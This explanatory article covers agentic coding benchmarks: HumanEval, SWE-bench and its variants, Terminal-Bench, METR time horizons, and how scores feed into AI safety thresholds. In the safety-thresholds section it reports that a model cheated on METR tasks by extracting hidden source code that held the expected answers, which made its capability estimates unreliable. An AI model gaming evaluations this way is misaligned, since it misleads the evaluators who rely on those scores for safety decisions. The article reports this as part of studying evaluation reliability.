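# What agentic coding benchmarks measure and what they miss

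## From writing one function to working in a computer environment

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed grading method that researchers use to compare AI systems. Coding benchmarks compare how well language models do software work. Language models are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text and code and that produce text in response to instructions. Until about 2023, the usual coding benchmark gave a model a description of one short function and graded the code it wrote. An agentic coding benchmark gives the model a whole software project, or a whole computer, to work in. The model works as an agent, which means that it acts, receives the result and acts again, often dozens of times, before the grading begins.

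Both kinds grade code by running it. A unit test is a few lines of code that call part of a program with a known input and check the output. If a function should add one to every number in a list, a test can call it with 1, 2, 3 and check for 2, 3, 4. This is fast, needs no human reader, and accepts any program that behaves correctly, however it is written. But it can miss faults that the test's author didn't think to check for.

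The main alternative in 2021 was to score a model's code by its textual overlap with a reference answer. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued against this in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, because many different programs can do the same thing. They also found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones.

### HumanEval and pass@k

The same paper introduced HumanEval, for years the standard test of code-writing models. It has 164 problems. Each has a function's first line, a description in English and an average of 7.7 unit tests, which the model doesn't see. The problems were written by hand because the paper's model, Codex, had trained on much of the public code on GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their projects, and that code included solutions to well-known programming puzzles. Writing new problems was an early precaution against contamination,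 the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data.

One of the easiest problems is `incr_list`. The prompt contains the function's name, a one-sentence description (return the list with each element raised by one), and two worked examples. A correct answer is one line long. The largest Codex model passed on about nine attempts in ten. In a harder problem, the prompt contains a function that scrambles a string by rotating its letters in groups of three, and the model has to write the function that unscrambles the string. The same model passed on about one attempt in two hundred.

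A month later, *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), another collection of single-function tasks. One of the team checked the training data for copies of the problems, so researchers have worried about contamination since these tests first appeared.

Since a language model's output is partly random, the same prompt gives different code on different attempts, and a score has to state how many attempts it allows. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. One could make k attempts and see whether any works, but the result would jump about from one trial to the next. Chen and colleagues instead made n attempts at each problem (200 in their case), counted the number c that passed, and calculated

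pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The bottom of the fraction counts all the sets of k attempts that one could draw from the n. The top counts the sets that contain only failures. The fraction is therefore the chance of drawing no success at all, and subtracting it from one gives the chance of drawing at least one. The benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

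If 3 of 10 attempts pass, the fraction that fail is 7/10, so pass@1 is 0.30, the plain success rate. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures. That fraction is 0.083, so pass@5 is 0.92. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ gives only 0.83, and Chen and colleagues showed that it is biased.

Scores depend heavily on k. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Chen and colleagues defended the larger number as a rough stand-in for the way programmers try an approach and then fix it. The comparison is very rough because the hundred attempts are independent, so no attempt can build on an earlier failure. The tests are also used to pick the successful attempt, and someone using the model for autocomplete has no tests to do this with. For software that people depend on, a more relevant measure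 may be pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent that succeeds three times in four has a pass^3 of about 42%.

### SWE-bench: repairing a real project

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) replaced invented exercises with tasks drawn from the history of real software projects. A project's code is stored in a repository. When a user finds a fault or wants a feature, they post a report, which GitHub calls an issue. A programmer can then propose a change to the code as a pull request, which the people who run the project accept or refuse. An accepted pull request that resolves an issue supplies a problem, a solution and often a way to check the solution, and SWE-bench turns these into a task.

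1. The builders look for an accepted pull request that resolves an issue and also changes the project's tests.
2. They divide it in two. The changes to test files become the hidden tests, and the remaining changes become the reference patch, which many papers call the gold patch.
3. They wind the repository back to its state just before the fix.
4. They run the hidden tests on this old code, once without the reference patch and once with it. At least one test must fail the first time and pass the second, or they discard the task.
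5. The AI system receives the text of the issue and the old code. It has to return a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add.
6. The grader takes a fresh copy of the old code, adds the hidden tests, applies the system's patch and runs everything.

The task counts as resolved only if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass still do. The second condition, which covers 51 tests in the median task, catches patches that fix the reported bug but break something else. A system's resolve rate is the share of tasks it resolves.

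These rules reduced about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects to 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from the web framework Django. The average issue is 195 words long. The average codebase has 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, and the average reference patch changes 33 lines in one or two files.

The first systems tested on SWE-bench were language models that wrote each patch in one attempt, not agents. A keyword search picked out files that resembled the issue, and the researchers put those files into the prompt. Claude 2, the best of these models, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. In almost half the cases, with a prompt of 27,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), the search found none of the files that the human programmer had edited. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 exactly those files, it still resolved only 4.8% of the tasks, and 5.9% when they also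 removed most of the code around the edited lines. Finding the right code was therefore a real part of the difficulty, but not all of it. In the main test, more than half of Claude 2's patches could not be applied to the code they were meant to change.

Some tasks were also unfair. For example, a hidden test might require the exact wording of a warning that the issue never mentions. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators to select better tasks. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 tasks drawn at random. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue explained clearly enough what to do, and on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI excluded a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 on either point, which removed 68.3% of the sample. It then kept as many of the remaining tasks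 as possible that reviewers thought would take a developer more than an hour, and added others at random to reach 500. Still, only 45 of the 500 are that long, and reviewers estimated that 196 would take under fifteen minutes. SWE-bench Verified became the version that companies quoted, until OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026.

### The agent loop and the harness

A programmer who receives a bug report will normally run the program, but the models in the first round of SWE-bench could not. An agent loop lets a model do this. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the loop works in OpenAI's current coding agent, which shares little with the 2021 Codex model except its name.

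The software around the model assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for the software to do something, such as run a command. The software carries out the tool call, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the updated prompt back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model produces an ordinary message. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and a model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, so the software also has to shorten the history as it grows.

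The model produces text, and the harness is everything else: the instructions, the tools, the code that runs commands, and the handling of memory. Many papers call this the "scaffold". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for what the model works from and "harness" for what makes it run, but few benchmark papers make this distinction. The term "evaluation harness" is more confusing, because it commonly refers to the software that starts the tasks and runs the grading.

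The first well-known harness for SWE-bench was *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024). It was based on the idea that a language model is a new kind of computer user and might do better with commands designed for it. It added a small set of special commands to an ordinary command line, a text interface in which one runs programs by typing commands. The search command lists up to 50 results, and if there are more, it suggests a narrower search instead. A file viewer shows 100 lines at a time, with line numbers. An editing command replaces a range of lines, but rejects the edit if the result has a serious syntax error. The harness also shortens all but the last five command outputs to a single line each.

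At every step, the model writes a short thought and one command. Most runs begin with a small script that reproduces the reported fault, or with a search for the code responsible. From about the fifth step on, the model mostly alternates between editing code and running it. SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, typically took 12 steps when it resolved a task and an average of 21 when it failed.

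On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks chosen to be more self-contained, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 2.67% when it had to write the patch in one go from retrieved files. The same model resolved 11% with a plain command line and a worked demonstration, and 18% with SWE-agent's commands. Small design choices also affected the result. The rate fell from 18% to 14.3% when the file viewer showed 30 lines at a time, and to 12.7% when it showed the entire file.

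Today's products let users add their own tools, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Its first public specification dates from November 2024, according to the technology blog of the media company Bertelsmann. Real Python's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* explains that a separate program, the server, offers actions that the AI application can discover and call, each with a name and typed inputs. In Bolin's example of a tool list, Codex's own shell tool accepts any command, while a weather service that the user has connected through MCP accepts only a latitude and a longitude. Using a shell and using a set of such tools are rather different tasks for a model, and benchmarks built on outside services came later than those built on code repositories.

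### Terminal-Bench: grading the state of a machine

In SWE-bench the product is always a patch, but much work at a computer produces something else, such as a running server, a trained model or a recovered file. Earlier tests of command-line skill were narrow. *TerminalWorld* (2026) traces them back to NL2Bash, a 2018 dataset for translating an English sentence into a single command. Terminal-Bench, released in 2025 with 80 tasks, covers whole jobs, such as building the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) from source code or fitting peaks to a light spectrum from a laboratory. Version 2.0, released in November 2025, has 89 tasks, and further versions have followed.

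*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four parts of each task: a written instruction, a container (an isolated environment that behaves like a separate small computer), a set of tests, and a solution that shows the task is possible. The agent works in the container until it says it is finished or runs out of time. The tests then check what it left there. Anthropic illustrates the principle with a flight-booking agent, which may say it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the reservation is in the database.

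Working in a computer environment can be far from writing code. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) describes a task in which the agent had to install Windows XP on an emulated computer running inside a Linux container. The installation alone took 30 to 60 minutes, and the agent had to watch the virtual disk grow to know when it was done. Because it was hard to be sure that the task itself was working, the agent also had to set up remote viewing of the screen. The maintainers left the task out of version 1.0 because it ran too long.

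Terminal-Bench came with its own agent, Terminus, which is deliberately simple so that it doesn't favour any company's model. Its only tool is a terminal window, which the model controls by sending keystrokes. This is enough to expose mistakes that no test of a single function would reveal. In the spectrum task, the data were not in the usual units, but Terminus still looked for the peaks at their usual positions. It also wrote that it would check its results, then missed peaks with negative height.

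### One bug in all three formats

Suppose a shop's Python program writes a monthly sales report that leaves out sales made on the last day of the month. For January, the program keeps only sales made up to "31 January", which it treats as midnight at the start of that day.

Somebody who already understands the fault could turn this into a HumanEval problem by writing the first line of a function, `sales_in_month(sales, year, month)`, and a description that says the last day of the month is included. The model then fills in three or four lines, and the tests check a February in a leap year and a sale at one minute to midnight. Passing shows that the model can handle dates in Python and follow a precise description. It doesn't show whether the model could have discovered that a report was wrong, found the fault, or worked out its cause.

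In the SWE-bench version, the model gets a few hundred files and the shopkeeper's complaint that the January total is lower than the till's. The complaint doesn't name a function. An agent might first suspect the rounding of prices, then write a short script that reproduces the missing sale, trace the error to the comparison, fix it and rerun the script. The patch must pass a hidden test with a sale on the afternoon of the 31st, and it must not break the existing tests for a weekly report that uses the same code. Those tests would catch a careless fix that moved the end of every period forward by a day, which would correct the monthly report but break the weekly one. The format therefore tests whether an agent can interpret a vague complaint, search the code and change it without side effects. Running and debugging code help the agent do this, but the score depends only on the patch, not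 on whether the shop ever gets a correct January report.

In the Terminal-Bench version, the agent works on the shop's machine and is told to correct the reports and produce January's again. The source code contains the same date comparison to fix, but the scheduled job runs an older installed copy of the program, so editing the source changes nothing until the agent reinstalls it. The database may also not be running. The tests that decide the score check the total in the January file, then start the job for February and check that file too. An agent that only typed the right total into January's file would pass the first check and fail the second. Fixing the comparison is a small part of the task compared with diagnosing the problem, installing the program and making sure it runs.

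In none of the three does anybody read the code.

### Why testing moved

Saturation is the reason people usually give first for the move beyond single-function tests. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. HumanEval scores rose from 28.8% in 2021 to 94.4% for the best method by 2024, according to Yang and colleagues. Terminal-Bench's maintainers apply a strict version of the idea to single tasks, and for version 4.0 they dropped two that every current model solved five times out of five. When Jimenez and colleagues introduced SWE-bench, they objected to saturated benchmarks and equally to problems that stand alone and take a few lines to solve. A harder set of single functions would have addressed only the first objection, so *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (Bhati, 2026) seems a little too simple in crediting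 HumanEval's saturation with prompting SWE-bench.

The second complaint seems to me the weightier in hindsight, if one goes by what the new formats added.

Programmers spend much of their day searching a large codebase, running it and acting on error messages, and the function tests involved none of this. Their closest equivalent to debugging was sampling a hundred answers and keeping the one that passed.

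The products changed as well. In 2021, GitHub Copilot suggested the next lines while a programmer typed, and a test of short completions suited it reasonably well. Current tools such as Claude Code and Codex read a repository, run commands, look at the failures and deliver a finished change. Many of them work through the terminal. As Terminal-Bench's launch statement points out, the terminal suits models that work with text and is easy to isolate from anything valuable.

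The remaining reason comes from safety policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, had a category for models that can act autonomously. In 2024 OpenAI described the ability to complete software engineering tasks unaided as a key component of the "Medium" risk level in that category. Tests of single functions are weak evidence of that ability. Using benchmarks for safety also makes underestimates more serious, because a team that underestimates a model may release something it should have held back. OpenAI gave this as a reason for cleaning up SWE-bench, where impossible tasks made models look less capable than they were. Safety evaluators care about elicitation for the same reason. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance through instructions, tools and computing budget.

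### What comes in with every added step

A HumanEval score depends on a few things besides the model, such as how random its output is set to be. Chen and colleagues found that the best setting for one attempt was different from the best setting for a hundred. An agentic benchmark score depends on many more things, including the wording of the instructions, the search tool, how much of a file the model is shown at once, the rule for removing old output from the model's context, the spending limit, the time limit and the speed of the machine. For example, an agent with two hours to install Windows XP gets several tries on a fast computer and perhaps two on a slow one.

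Errors also carry over from one step to the next. In Yang and colleagues' runs, an attempt to edit a file had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but that fell to 57.2% after a single failed edit. A harness that prevents the first failure therefore saves more than one step. Removing the worked demonstration from the plain command-line setup lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score on SWE-bench Lite from 11% to 7.33%. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's scores on the same tasks ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% across the harnesses on the public leaderboard in August 2024. Anthropic accordingly defines evaluating an agent as evaluating the harness and the model together.

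One remedy is to give every model the same simple harness. Terminus does this for Terminal-Bench. SWE-bench has a "Bash Only" ranking, named after a common command-line program, because its main leaderboard mixes simple loops with systems that make several attempts and review them. Using the same harness makes the comparison between models fairer, but it tests them in a setup that few customers use. At its launch, Terminal-Bench let agents connect through MCP only to tools that Terminal-Bench itself defined, and left support for other tools for later. It therefore could not measure how agents used a tool like Bolin's weather service, which was in the tool list beside the shell.

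## Published scores and what people infer from them

In 2023 the best model on SWE-bench resolved about 2% of the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up set of 500 tasks, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. That month OpenAI dropped the test and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best pass rate on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

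These figures are a poor measure of how fast models are improving. Pro appeared in September 2025, so the two periods overlap, and some of the same models contributed to a gain of 6 percentage points on Verified and 57 on Pro. This is partly because Verified scores had less room to rise. Even so, the share of failed tasks fell by about a quarter on Verified, compared with about three-quarters on Pro. The rest of the difference must come from what the tests contain and how people ran them.

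### SWE-Bench Pro

The data company Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro because it thought that models had probably seen Verified's code in training, that the projects were too alike and that the tasks were too easy. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects: a public set of 731 tasks from 11 projects, a held-out set of 858 from 12 more, and a commercial set of 276 from the private code of 18 start-ups. For the public set, Scale AI chose code under copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share that software on the same terms. It assumed that AI companies would leave such code out of their training data for legal reasons, but the code is still on the internet.

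SWE-bench Pro uses the same format as SWE-bench. SWE-bench Verified excluded vague issues, whereas Scale had people rewrite them for Pro. Each task has a clear problem statement and a list of requirements that specify what the code must do but not how to do it. The average solution changes 107 lines in four files, compared with 33 lines in the original SWE-bench.

In the first SWE-Bench Pro results, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both scored about 23% on the public tasks. On the commercial tasks, which come from start-ups, GPT-5 scored 14.9% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 17.8%. Scale took the lower scores as the more realistic measure of how models handle unfamiliar code. That may be right, but the commercial tasks could also be harder, and the scores can't distinguish between the two explanations. OpenAI has since withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark after estimating that about 30% of the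 tasks are broken. A repaired version, SWE-Bench Pro V2, has followed.

Both the model and the harness also changed between the 23.3% and 80.3% scores. GPT-5 scored 23.3% in the SWE-agent harness, while Wombatech, a website that tracks these results, attributes the 80.3% to Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's own harness. The published figures aren't enough to determine how much of the 57-point gain came from each change. In June 2026, Wombatech listed two other scores that people were quoting as the best on Pro: 59.1% for GPT-5.4 in Scale's standard setup and 47.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the commercial set.

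### The harder tests of 2026

As scores on Pro rose, other groups published harder tests. Of these, DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, is the most similar to SWE-bench. Its 113 problems in five languages are based on real projects, but people wrote both the problems and the tests from scratch, so there is no original fix for a model to have memorized. One task is to extend a small programming language so that its users can take every second or third item of a list. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an article from June 2026, reports that DeepSWE's instructions are shorter than Pro's and its solutions about five and a half times as long.

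ProgramBench, by researchers at Meta, Stanford and Harvard, gives an agent a compiled program that it can run and the program's documentation. The agent has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from entr, which runs a command whenever a file changes, to ffmpeg, a large tool for processing audio and video. By June, no model had passed every test for any program, so the ranking counts the programs on which a model passes at least 95% of the tests.

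Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents ten tasks in private production code licensed from the businesses that use it. In one task, a billing service has been sending invoices without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service for each buyer's address, and some charge no tax. The agent has to handle all three cases, deal with addresses the tax service rejects, and report each settled sale to that service. The instruction describes the rules, but the agent has to find the code they apply to.

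The table gives the best score on each test at the date shown.

| Test | System | Score | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, public set | Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's harness | 80.3% | June 2026 | Wombatech |
| DeepSWE | GPT-5.5, mini-swe-agent | 70% | June 2026 | *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* |
| Real-SWE | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 38.8% | September 2026 | Specific Labs |
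| ProgramBench, 95% rule | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3% | June 2026 | *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* |

These scores depend on the harness and the tasks as well as the model, so they aren't marks out of a hundred for programming. The tasks were chosen so that current models would fail many of them. Even a single model, whose ability is the same throughout, gets very different scores. Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced 2.5% of the programs in ProgramBench. It scored 47.1% on Pro's commercial tasks, and Anthropic reports 53.4% on the public ones. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) collects leaderboard entries in which it scored from 58.0% to 79.8% on Terminal-Bench, depending on the harness.

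One response is to average several tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a Coding Agent Index that gives equal weight to three tests: FrontierCode-AA 2.0 (132 changes to open-source projects), Terminal-Bench 4.1 (66 terminal tasks) and SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA (124 questions about how a codebase works). Agents attempt each task three times. Averaging reduces the effect of any one test's quirks, but scores of 90, 50 and 10 have the same average as three scores of 50. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* advises readers to look at the separate results too.

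The index also changes over time. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists eight versions between May and November 2026. SWE-Bench Pro left the index in June, and DeepSWE, which replaced it, left in October. Terminal-Bench went from version 2.0 to 4.1, and Artificial Analysis changed the grading of the codebase questions several times. Comparing a May score with a November score therefore can't show progress unless someone runs the older agents on the newer tests.

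### Choosing a model

People most often use scores to decide which model to pay for. Large gaps are somewhat useful for this. GPT-5.5 scores 70% on DeepSWE and Gemini 3 Flash scores 5%, and a change of harness seems very unlikely to reverse that order.

Buyers more often have to choose between models with close scores. The companies' own figures on SWE-Bench Pro put GPT-5.4 (57.7%) ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 (53.4%). *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reports results for both models in Terminus 2, the plain terminal harness from Terminal-Bench. In that harness, Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 50.5%, reversing the order. Neither ranking helps a buyer who doesn't know which harness the model will work in.

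Real-SWE avoids part of this problem by testing each model in a coding product that engineers would use, but it has only ten tasks. Each system attempted each task eight times, so Fable 5.1's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra amounts to 31 successes against 27, out of 80 attempts each. A single task solved on every attempt adds ten points to a score, so a five-point lead is too small to choose a supplier by, even though the tasks are closer to a company's own work than anything in Verified.

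### How fast capability grows

A percentage score has no natural unit, so it is hard to say what "twice as capable" would mean. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time as the unit. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model is expected to complete with 50% probability.

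METR first hires professionals in software, machine learning and security to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no usable time, someone estimates it. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the record of passes and failures. In the form that METR (2026) explains, with the logarithms multiplied out, the chance of success on a task of length t is

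P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

For each model, METR chooses the values of h and β that make the model's actual results most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a group of similar ones, so that no group dominates. The model has a 50% chance of success on a task of length h, so h is the 50% horizon. The value of β controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the length at which the model should succeed four times in five, is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours.

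METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the longest horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or every 131 days if one starts in 2023. Forecasters use this trend directly. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January she expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the low and high cases. By March she thought this much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier.

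*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements using a new suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can manage tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's original trend reached a month of human work, or 167 hours, in 2030. At the newer rate, models would get there in 2027, after two more doublings.

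Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Only five of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and METR called anything above 16 hours unreliable. Better results can also lower the estimate. When METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Opus 4.6's actual failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes.

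Human completion time may also be an uneven scale of difficulty for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AI systems. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's estimates for leading models passed through that range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so the trend since 2023 probably looks somewhat steeper than the underlying progress. This doesn't account for the later growth, all of which took place on longer tasks.

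METR trusts the slope more than any single value. That seems right, because an error that affects all models alike moves the whole line up or down but barely changes the doubling time. Errors concentrated in the longest tasks are more worrying because they distort the part of the line that people extrapolate.

### Safety thresholds

OpenAI uses coding scores in decisions under its Preparedness Framework. The current version has a category for AI self-improvement, with "High" and "Critical" thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the High threshold in that category.

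METR (2026) tested the largest of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that the evidence for such a judgement can be fragile. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400) if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these numbers robust, but still concluded that the model was below the Critical threshold, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

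That conclusion is reasonable for a model that looks much like its rivals, provided the rivals are also below the threshold. Scores that only rank models can't establish whether they are.

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for the speed of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that it applies when Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to advance twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to AI research, with AI as the plausible cause. Benchmarks are used here to measure the pace of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate for Anthropic as roughly double the earlier pace, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. Part of the evidence for this acceleration is faster growth on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI compiles from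 many benchmarks.

The threshold of two lies in the middle of that interval, so the estimate alone can't settle whether progress has crossed it. Outsiders can't settle it from the rest of the evidence either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, and said it based this on its expectations of future models.

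### Handing over work

An AI with a 12-hour horizon fails half of its attempts at tasks that take a person 12 hours. METR (2026), a list of limitations by one of the measure's main authors, therefore rejects the inference that such an AI can be given any job that takes a person less than 12 hours. Some jobs are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially where mistakes are hard to spot, and METR's suite is far too small to measure a horizon at that success rate.

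Failures aren't spread evenly across tasks. METR looked at GPT-5, whose time horizon was then a little over two hours, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is better for a manager than even odds on every task, provided that somebody can tell in advance which group a task belongs to.

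The human experts in METR's comparison had little or no background for each task, like a new hire or a freelancer. An engineer who has worked on a program for years could do many of the same jobs faster, and would know things that no written instruction contains. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic grading, which most jobs lack. The horizon varies with the type of work, and METR found it 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen.

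Even a reliable horizon wouldn't show how much labour is saved. That depends on how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and repairing it, which the score leaves out. METR's author adds that doubling the horizon doesn't necessarily double the degree of automation, because failures on longer tasks may be more complicated and take more human effort to fix.

### From a higher score to a more able model

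All these inferences assume that a model with a higher score is better at software work in general. The first limit on that assumption is the range of tasks in the test. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, reports that 87% of Verified's tasks are bug fixes, 9% ask for new features and 4% ask for existing code to be reorganised. Five projects supply over 80% of the tasks, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Tasks that reviewers expected to take under 15 minutes change five lines on average. The time estimates may be a little low, since four such tasks took engineers 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes in a METR trial, but these are still small jobs.

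Brand and Denain concluded that a near-perfect score on SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium issues in Python projects by themselves. That is a much narrower ability than doing a software engineer's job. They judged the tasks mostly sound, but estimated that 5% to 10% of them have errors. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page.

Models can also improve on one benchmark without improving on similar ones. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) studied seven public models that other teams had trained further on recordings of agents fixing issues like those in SWE-bench. The extra training made the models better at fixing such issues. For example, Skywork-SWE resolved 38.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while the model it started from resolved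 7.0%.

Shibaev and colleagues also tested the seven models, and the models they started from, on other tasks in the code of Django, the project that supplies nearly half of Verified. The models had to write a missing function from its description, finish a half-written one, or find and repair a broken one. They also solved self-contained puzzles from a benchmark called LiveCodeBench. In 28 comparisons, the model with extra training scored lower than its starting model 18 times and higher 10 times. Six of the ten gains were in writing functions from a description. On repair, which seems the most similar task to fixing issues, six of the seven models got worse. Skywork-SWE fell from 47.4% to 41.8%.

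The study is limited because it started from small open models from 2024 and 2025 and gave each model one attempt per task. It also used no harness, so models trained to work through tool calls had to answer in a single response. The smaller differences may be noise, but the study does show that a 31-point gain on Verified does not always carry over to repairing code in the same project.

Gorinova and colleagues raise a different objection, that a score belongs to the model and its harness together, so you can't tell from a rising pass rate which of them improved. For example, when Epoch upgraded its harness, environments and token limits for Verified in February 2026 and re-evaluated key models, their scores rose significantly although the models were the same. Gorinova and colleagues want every leaderboard entry to record the exact model, harness, environment and dataset, and to include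 at least one comparison that changes something other than the model. They build agent systems themselves, at the company Tessl, and the Terminal-Bench entries they rely on come from separate teams, not from a controlled experiment. Still, their request is modest, and following it would have made the Pro series much easier to interpret.

Scores on many different tests do rise together, which counts against these criticisms. Shibaev and colleagues accept that when models differ greatly in capability, the stronger ones do better on most tasks. Their criticism concerns models with similar scores and models trained for one test. The pattern also holds on code that no model is likely to have seen. On Real-SWE, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 13 of 80 attempts, while GPT-6 Astra, in the same product, succeeded in 27. Ten tasks is a small sample, but it is hard to attribute a jump of that size on private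 code to remembered answers or to training for SWE-bench.

So the general improvement is real, but how far it extends is an open question. Nearly all these tests consist of tasks that software can grade, and developers can train models on any such task by rewarding the attempts that pass. Scores could therefore rise together across dozens of benchmarks while models improve more slowly at work that is hard to grade. METR's November update gives some support to this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its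 capabilities index.

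## Audits of the tasks and their tests

An agent can fail a benchmark task because it can't do the work, or because the task is faulty and the hidden tests reject good solutions. It can also pass with a wrong solution if the tests are weak. Auditors check the tasks one by one to find those that give misleading results.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) defines a valid task as one where every solution that follows the instruction passes and every other solution fails. Nobody can try every possible solution, so auditors look for signs that a task breaks this rule. They run the reference patch, which should pass. They check whether the hidden tests require anything that a reader of the instruction couldn't know. They also read attempts by strong models, because a sensible patch that fails is often the first sign of a faulty task.

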